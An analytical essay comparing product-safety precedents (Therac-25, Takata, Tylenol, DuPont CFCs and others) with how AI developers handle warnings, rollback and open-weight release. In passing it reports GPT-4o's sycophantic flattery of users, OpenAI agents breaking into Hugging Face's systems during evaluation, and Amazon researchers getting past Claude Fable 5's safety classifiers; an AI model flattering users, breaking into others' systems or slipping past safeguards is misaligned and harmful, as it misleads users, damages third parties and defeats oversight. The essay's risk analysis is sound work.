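Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays, and eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical locks that guarded against a wrong setting, but AECL left much of this work to software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987.

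In the first accident, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that he had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and the engineers told him it could not.

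After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It modified the design and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after certain malfunctions, so that an operator could not resume treatment by pressing a single key. AECL instead reduced the number of times the operator could do this from five to three.

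Because of the claimed safety improvement, staff at the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington, did not believe an overdose was possible when a patient developed striped burns that December. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

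In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, received a radiation overdose that killed him five months later. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled them saying they knew of no other overexposures. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it fatally burned another patient. Hager and the operator repeated the keystrokes from that treatment until they found that editing the treatment settings very quickly triggered the fault. AECL could reproduce it only after Hager explained that speed mattered. The company reported the accident to the FDA within days, and the FDA declared the machine defective in May. A different software error caused the sixth overdose the following January.

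The Therac-25 injuries were quick and severe, and the victims were identifiable, but the evidence connecting the injuries was scattered. The machine's display showed too small a dose, or none. Cancer patients can have damaged skin for other reasons, and the hospitals did not know about one another's accidents. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA. Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 had the same editing error, but its protective circuits stopped the beam. The only symptom at a training centre in Chicago was that fuses blew whenever new students used the machine.

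Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 on 19 August 2016. Within two weeks it knew of 35 phones that had overheated or burned, roughly 1 in 70,000 of the 2.5 million or so made. It stopped sales and offered replacements, but some of those also caught fire, including one on an airliner at the gate in Louisville, Kentucky. Samsung abandoned the phone on 11 October. It estimated the cost at more than $5 billion.

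Samsung acted before it understood the fault. It had blamed one supplier's batteries, and its investigation did not show until January 2017 that the other supplier's batteries had a different defect. But people could see that a phone had caught fire without knowing why. AECL took its failure to find a mechanism as a reason to doubt that its machine had hurt anyone, and for ten months no outsider could prove that it had.

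Samsung's customers could also switch products more easily. Someone who distrusted the Note 7 could buy another phone the same day, and aviation regulators were telling passengers not to turn it on. A hospital couldn't replace a radiotherapy machine so easily. With only two cases, we can't determine how much of Samsung's speed came from its customers' freedom to leave and how much from the clarity of the evidence. But the cases suggest that fast harm puts much less pressure on a firm when outsiders need the firm's help to identify the cause.

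### Gradual harm to users

Some AI harms resemble low-level exposure to a chemical. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of hiring software. A candidate can see an explicit rejection, but software that repeatedly ranks her slightly lower can do as much damage over the years without her knowing. The essay also describes a long dispute over small doses of radiation and toxic chemicals. Some scientists assume that harm falls in proportion to the dose all the way to zero, and others assume that it disappears below a threshold. The choice of assumption can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. Researchers studying chatbots also have no agreed unit of dose, and the product may change while they are measuring it.

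Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is a much more visible harm, with identifiable victims, but tracing it to the chatbot is still difficult. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The companies agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no court would rule on causation in those cases.

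Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By the end of January 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot had caused a suicide.

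The chat logs record exactly what each user was exposed to, which gives the plaintiffs an advantage the asbestos workers lacked. But the logs cannot show what a user would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect, or if it prevented more suicides than it caused.

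About 14 Americans in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so a study would need about 3.1 million people in each group to detect a 20 per cent increase among chatbot users over one year. ChatGPT has enough users, but finding millions of similar people who don't use chatbots would be harder, since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

The companies nevertheless changed their products before any court had ruled on causation. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Named victims, grieving parents and quotable transcripts probably mattered more than proof of causation. If chatbots made millions of users slightly lonelier, there would be none of these, and I expect companies would respond much more slowly.

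### Sudden actions by agents

When an AI agent deletes a database or breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm is immediate and the victim knows about it. The victim is often a business with its own engineers and lawyers, and the agent usually leaves logs. This kind of AI harm is the most like a burning phone on all four properties. If the precedents apply, developers should respond to it faster than to gradual harm.

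Attribution could still fail as it did with the Therac-25. The developer or the customer running the agent usually has the most complete logs, so the victim may need their help to trace the harm. An agent's behaviour can also depend on chance and on an unusual sequence of events. Suppose an agent does something destructive in 1 run out of 10,000. A developer that investigates a complaint by running the agent 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer then told the customer that the agent could not have been responsible, it would be repeating AECL's mistake.

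### When the first disaster is the last

A developer could not learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone or left people permanently unable to correct what AI systems were doing, even if it were fast, visible and easy to trace, because there would be no later decision to improve. Samsung could learn from 35 overheated phones, and even AECL eventually added hardware safeguards. To avoid an irrecoverable catastrophe, a developer has to learn from smaller incidents.

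Dangerous incidents that end harmlessly are ambiguous evidence about the chance of catastrophe, which depends on how often dangerous incidents occur and how likely each is to escalate. Each harmless ending should raise our estimate of how often they occur and slightly lower our estimate of how likely they are to escalate. But a run of harmless endings is weak reassurance. If every incident had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that the first twenty all ended harmlessly. Later incidents may also involve more capable systems, in which case the early ones are weaker evidence about them.

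People tend to give too much weight to a good outcome when they judge a risky decision. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure or to a near-miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both. In further experiments, people who knew about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so giving them a more accurate probability might not be enough to change their choice.

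How a near-miss affects risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held across levels of expertise.

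Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) helps explain the difference. People who learned of an earlier near-miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane than people who learned of no near-miss or of one with obvious bad consequences. Their general willingness to take risks was the same, but learning of the harmless near-miss had made them more optimistic.

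These experiments tested individuals, mostly on hazards very different from AI, so we cannot use them to estimate how large the effect would be in a company deciding whether to release a model. But they are a reason to doubt that minor AI incidents will automatically make developers careful. A developer whose agents escape a test environment without hurting anyone may conclude that its safeguards worked, which would be harder to conclude if the agents had damaged another company's systems.

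Managers can influence whether employees see an incident as a disaster averted or as proof that the system is resilient. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study in which people at NASA were more likely to recognise near-misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when a project's significance was clear. Employees of an AI company probably believe their work is significant, but they may doubt that safety takes priority over the launch date. They may also disagree about how to interpret an incident, and Dillon points out in *Close encounters* that researchers have yet to establish which view prevails when people who hold opposing views must decide as a group.

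## Patching, rollback and release that cannot be undone

A company that misses a danger before release may still be able to correct it afterwards, and AI developers can usually make corrections much faster than the firms in the precedents could. Most commercial AI models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can switch every customer back to an older model within a day or so. Asbestos could not be withdrawn this way, and it is still in the walls of buildings from the 1960s.

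It isn't obvious how this difference should change the prediction. Quick correction limits the harm from a bad release, but it also makes releasing less risky for developers, so they may release models they would otherwise have held back.

### Sixty-seven million airbag inflators

The Takata airbag recall shows how slow it can be to fix a physical product after it has been sold. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made inflators with a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator can explode when the airbag opens and throw metal fragments at the driver. Defective inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States since 2009, and carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026).

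By November 2014 carmakers had repaired about 6 per cent of the nearly 8 million American vehicles recalled over air bags in the previous two years, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). The recall then grew faster than the repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016) reported that by December 2016 garages had replaced 12.5 million inflators, or 18 per cent of the 69 million that regulators eventually expected to recall. *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, put the number repaired "or otherwise accounted for" at about 50 million out of 67 million. In 2026 more than 4.8 million vehicles still had the old inflators, according to data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, published by Dealership Guy.

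In December 2016, American officials knew of 11 of the 28 deaths. The other 17 came to light after the recall had been running for years.

Carmakers fail to repair many recalled cars, partly because they can't find them. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87 per cent for cars up to three years old, whose owners still take them to the dealer, and lower for older cars, which change hands often. In one trial, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the owner records were wrong. Up to 30 per cent of the Takata vehicles were unreachable, for instance because they had been exported, or scrapped without paperwork.

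The regulator cannot force owners to bring their cars in for repair. On 1 December 2026 the trustee of the fund that compensates Takata's victims asked the states to refuse registration renewals until owners complete the repair, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. When a developer patches a hosted model, users don't have to do anything, and they usually can't keep the faulty version even if they prefer it.

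### Why a quick fix can lead to more releases

Suppose a firm expects a benefit B from releasing a product. There is a probability p that the product is harmful, in which case it would cost the firm H if nobody ever fixed it. Let f be the share of that harm that happens before a fix takes effect. Releasing pays if

B > pHf.

Suppose a product has a benefit B of 1 and a probability p of 0.1 of causing harm H of 50, and let f be the share of that harm that occurs before the firm fixes the product. If the firm can't fix it at all, f is 1 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 × 1, or 5. This exceeds the benefit, so the firm withholds the product. If the firm can fix it after a twentieth of the harm has occurred, f is 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.25, so the firm releases it. The warning is equally strong in both cases, but being able to fix the product raises the expected harm from 0 to 0.25 because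 the firm now releases it.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) modelled this incentive in ordinary software, where a vendor can release a program early with bugs and repair it later. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million, so a vendor with a large market has reason to do this. In the model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patches.

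Early release is often good for customers in that model, since they get to use the program sooner and a patch can fix the bugs. That conclusion doesn't extend to harms to people who never bought the product. The vendor may also bear little of the cost of those harms, in which case its own H is much smaller than society's. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor that hosts its software bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. But an AI developer that hosts its model still bears only the cost of its own outages, and not the cost to a hospital when a criminal uses the model to attack it.

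How well the rule works depends on how accurately the firm estimates f. With the same numbers, the expected loss from shipping exceeds the benefit once f is above 0.2. A firm that believes f is 0.05 when it is really 0.5 will ship and face an expected loss of 2.5, two and a half times the benefit.

A fix takes three steps: somebody notices the harm, the firm decides to act, and its engineers change the model. Hosting shortens only the last step. Suppose the harm would build up steadily over a year. If the firm notices after three days and needs one more to restore the old model, then f, the share of the harm that occurs before the fix, is 4/365, or about 0.01. If noticing takes six months, as it easily could with a slow harm to users, f is about 0.5, even though the engineers still need only a day. If the harm comes all at once, f is 1 however fast they work.

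Boeing seems to have made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX. After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, it began work on a software fix, and the aircraft kept flying with new instructions for pilots. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. Because that risk was spread over several decades, a wait of a few months looked tolerable. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, before the fix was ready.

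### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI adjusts a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and training it to produce more of what scores well. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

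The model did well on most of the automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for how its models should behave has an entire section against sycophancy.

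OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few testers. It relied on the numbers, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people could have used the faulty version.

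This is a small example of a firm going ahead after a warning, though the warning was vague and the metrics contradicted it. It isn't direct evidence that easy rollback tempts developers to ship, since OpenAI said it went ahead because users liked the model and didn't mention rollback as a factor. Still, a company that had to visit every customer to undo an update would probably have given its testers' warning more weight.

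The low f was also partly luck. The change was sudden and obvious, so users could compare the model with the one they had used a week before, which they could not have done if the fault had been there for months. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, died on 11 April, before the update went out. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If ChatGPT did contribute, it was through an earlier version, which rolling back the update would not have fixed.

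OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. This policy would have stopped the April update. But the company also says that its tests won't catch every problem and that real-world use helps it find the subtler ones, so it still relies on fixing some faults after release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

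OpenAI chose to reverse its update, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a model within hours because the US government had left it little choice.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

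Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary and other officials that his company's researchers had got the model to produce information useful for cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

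CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that he had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the episode a misunderstanding and says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over that finding.

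Most of the public technical evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it is Anthropic's own. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes an outside expert who had read that report and also thought it should never have led to export controls. If Anthropic and the expert are right, the shutdown removed very little risk, since anyone could have done the same work with another model.

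The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. Switching the model off had taken hours, but repairing it and satisfying the government took 19 days.

The Fable case therefore confirms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether developers will choose to. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and a withdrawal would have disrupted its customers. If Sacks's account is accurate, the company declined to withdraw the model until the law required it. The technical part of f was tiny, and the decision-making part depended on who had the authority.

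### When it pays to wait

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why a decision maker who is still learning should be especially reluctant to do something irreversible. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the wild valley back. Keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call the option value of waiting.

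Suppose a developer would gain 10 from publishing a safe model and lose 50 from publishing a dangerous one, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If another month of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 9, the developer could wait and publish only if the model proved safe. Waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, about twice that of publishing now.

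This depends on learning something in the meantime. If the tests revealed nothing, the month's delay would be pure loss.

If the developer could instead withdraw a dangerous model after 5 per cent of the harm had occurred, releasing now would be worth 9 − 0.25, or 8.75, which is more than waiting would be worth. The same reasoning that supports delaying an irreversible release therefore supports going ahead with a reversible one. Waiting becomes the better choice once f, the share of the harm that occurs before withdrawal, exceeds 0.18.

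### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to correct it. Anyone can copy the files, run them on their own machines and train the model further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can publish a better version later but can't delete the old one from other people's disks, so f is close to 1.

OpenAI behaved as if it mattered that released weights cannot be recalled. On 31 January 2025, Sam Altman said he thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, according to the programmer Simon Willison. By July OpenAI had an open model ready and planned to publish it the following week, but Altman postponed the release to run more safety tests. Gizmodo reported that he wrote, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely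 over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying that the model "can't be deprecated", or retired, once released.

After a delay of about three weeks, OpenAI published two open models on 5 August. Before release, it trained the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. Informative tests like this one make it worthwhile to delay a release.

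A few months earlier, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, so the contrast suggests that irreversibility makes a developer more careful. But the models and the risks were different, and OpenAI may also have delayed because a weaker model would have looked bad beside Kimi K2, a strong open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day Altman announced the delay.

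Open models also limit how much a closed developer achieves by withdrawing its own. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Anthropic's more recent tests, run after the Fable suspension, are consistent with a short lag, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. But the tasks were easy, and the lag may be longer for the hardest ones. If the lag is still a matter of months, withdrawing a dangerous model keeps the capability off the market only for that long, unless the publishers of open models hold back too.

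### What a rollback leaves behind

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights gains the same access that an open release would have given them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In the earlier example, f was 0.05 and the firm shipped. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that someone steals the weights, which would raise f to 1, the average f is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.24. The expected loss is then 1.2, and the firm should hold back. Poor security therefore makes a release harder to undo than the developer thinks.

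Users can also make it hard to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to the old model, some of them as a companion, and they protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not remove it from ChatGPT for good until February 2026. Companies that build a model into their products depend on it in a more practical way, and some of the organisations that lost Mythos in June 2026 had been using it to find flaws in their own systems. Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it stays in service, so a developer that plans to release now and reconsider later may find it harder to reverse the release than it expected.

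Restoring an old model doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. A chatbot's bad advice may do no harm if nobody follows it, but an agent acts on its own and can send money, publish private files or delete records that have no backup. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, stopping them could end the attack but not undo it. As developers sell more agents and fewer chatbots, f should rise even if rollback stays as fast.

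Those agents were still under evaluation at the time, so there was no public release to reverse. Rolling back a customer release also doesn't affect a model that the developer's own staff use, and staff may rely on it for months before anyone outside hears of it. If the model has written some of its successor's code or training data in that time, the developer would still have to check the successor for the earlier model's mistakes after switching that model off.

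## Firms that gave up revenue over safety

Some firms have stopped selling a dangerous product before anyone forced them to. If many have done so, the first premise of the argument from precedent, that warned firms usually go ahead, is false. But companies like to present ordinary business decisions as matters of conscience, so we need to know what each firm gave up and what would have happened if it had kept selling the product.

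A counter-precedent is a past case in which a warned firm withheld, withdrew or delayed a product at real cost to itself. It is useful for predicting what an AI developer will do if it passes four tests:

1. The firm bore a real cost.
2. No regulator or court was about to compel it.
3. It acted before the harm was widespread.
4. The restraint lasted as long as the danger did.

A firm that stops selling a product over safety loses the profit it would have made by carrying on, which can be much less than the sales it says it gave up. Dropping a failing product therefore doesn't show what the firm would do with a successful one. It also matters whether the firm was forced to stop, because a firm that expects a ban next year gives up only one year's sales, while AI developers can usually release a model without anyone's permission. A firm that waits until thousands of people have died is responding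 to the deaths rather than the warning, which would be too late to prevent an irrecoverable catastrophe. If a firm starts selling again while the danger remains, it has only postponed the harm.

### Tylenol

In late September 1982, someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Moore (1982), in *The fight to save Tylenol*, describes how the company's chairman, James Burke, went to Washington the following Monday wanting to recall all the extra-strength capsules. The FBI advised against it because the poisoner would think he was winning, and the FDA worried about alarming the public. The next day, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed to a recall. Johnson & Johnson took back 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million at retail.

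The company clearly wasn't compelled to carry out the recall, since the authorities had at first asked it to do less. It also acted while the known cyanide deaths were confined to one city. The recall cost about $100 million before tax, and Tylenol had accounted for about 7 per cent of the company's sales and 15 to 20 per cent of its profits.

However, much of that income would have disappeared anyway. Sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80 per cent, and 61 per cent of the Tylenol users surveyed said they were unlikely to buy the extra-strength capsules again. Leaving the bottles on the shelves would not have won those customers back, and another death could have destroyed the brand. Burke also told Moore that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company.

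The recall's weakness is that it didn't last. Johnson & Johnson unveiled triple-sealed packaging on 11 November, and capsules were due back in shops a few weeks later, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). In February 1986 a New York woman died after taking Tylenol capsules containing cyanide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. The company gave up over-the-counter capsules altogether only after her death, and sold solid "caplets" instead.

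Tylenol recovered, and Johnson & Johnson spun it off with its other consumer brands in 2023. But the company did not always act as quickly as it had in 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010) contrasts Burke's decision, which took six days, with a later recall of Tylenol and other medicines. The company decided to widen that recall twenty months after the first reports of nausea, and only after an FDA investigation had found multiple problems.

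### DuPont and CFCs

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of its total revenue. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Between his statement and the announcement, an international team of scientists reported that ozone levels had already fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe.

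DuPont may have expected to gain from this apparently large sacrifice. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that CFCs had become only marginally profitable, and that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont had stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s. It needed governments to create a market for the substitutes by restricting CFCs everywhere.

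DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998), so expiring patents don't explain why it acted. The substitutes were still a risk, because they required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment and DuPont faced strong foreign competitors. But taking a commercial risk in the hope of higher profits is not the kind of sacrifice an AI developer would make by withholding its best model.

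DuPont also fails the tests on compulsion and timing. The 1987 Montreal Protocol already provided for halving CFC production, Congress was considering stricter limits, and the ozone layer was visibly thinner. The company kept to its decision but was slow to set a date. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own deadline for CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

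Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. According to The Intercept (2018), one that DuPont developed traps 3,922 times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and DuPont's former subsidiary Chemours was still selling it in 2018.

### Cigarettes at a pharmacy

In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 shops, and it stopped that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, including other things that smokers bought on the same visit. No national ban was coming, although a few cities, including San Francisco and Boston, had already banned tobacco sales in pharmacies. Its large rival Walgreens kept selling cigarettes. CVS has not resumed selling them.

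The $2 billion CVS gave up was about 1.6 per cent of its revenue, which rose by about 10 per cent that year anyway. Much of CVS's business is managing prescription benefits for employers and insurers, who prefer a supplier that doesn't sell products that harm their members' health. CVS soon offered these clients a plan under which members paid up to $15 extra for a prescription filled at a pharmacy that sold tobacco. Ending cigarette sales therefore helped CVS compete for its main customers.

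CVS fails the test on timing because it stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, 50 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. By then, cigarettes were killing about 480,000 Americans a year. Smokers could also easily buy them elsewhere. CVS's own researchers estimated that total cigarette sales fell by about 1 per cent in the states where it had a large share of the pharmacy market.

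### Police use of facial recognition

Three technology companies limited their sales of facial recognition in one week of June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its software, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law on the subject. Researchers had shown two years earlier that commercial systems for analysing faces made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

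No federal law was about to force these decisions, and the public knew of few wrongful arrests at the time. But the companies gave up hardly any revenue. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, was paying about $7 a month. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI also kept selling the technology, so police forces could still get it.

In 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. The moratorium covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had started a project using Rekognition, and Amazon said this did not breach the moratorium. Microsoft has kept its restriction, and in 2024 it barred American police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British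 government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

| Decision | Real cost? | No compulsion expected? | Before widespread harm? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol recall, 1982 | Yes, though less than it seems | Yes | Yes | No |
| DuPont and CFCs, 1988 | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |
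| CVS and tobacco, 2014 | Yes, but small | Yes | No | Yes |
| IBM and facial recognition, 2020 | Hardly any | Yes | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Amazon and facial recognition, 2020 | Hardly any | Yes | Arguably | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Microsoft and facial recognition, 2020 | Hardly any | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

None of the six decisions passes all four tests, so the best-known examples give little reason to be confident that a developer would hold back at great cost to itself. They also don't show that genuine restraint is rare, because products that their makers quietly abandon seldom enter the records.

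### What a recall costs shareholders

If recalls are very expensive, firms should take more care not to sell dangerous products. Economists have tried to measure the cost with event studies. They use the movement of the whole stock market to predict how a company's shares would have moved without the recall, then treat the gap between the predicted and actual movement as investors' estimate of what the recall cost.

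*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) examined drug recalls between 1974 and 1982. In the ten trading days around news of a recall, the makers lost an average of about 6 per cent of their market value. The direct costs, such as destroying the stock, averaged about half of 1 per cent. Jarrell and Peltzman could not fully explain the gap, but thought much of it was lost goodwill. Rival drug companies' shares also fell, by about 1 per cent.

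Tylenol is one of their cases, with a loss of 16 per cent. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* puts the decline at about 29 per cent, or $2.31 billion, so the estimates are sensitive to the method. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found losses far above the direct costs. He took this to support the theory that a brand name assures quality because its owner would lose so much by selling a bad product.

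The evidence on cars is weaker. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that large car recalls cost the maker about 1.6 per cent of its value on average. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, corrected problems in Jarrell and Peltzman's sample and found little evidence of significant losses for the makers or their rivals.

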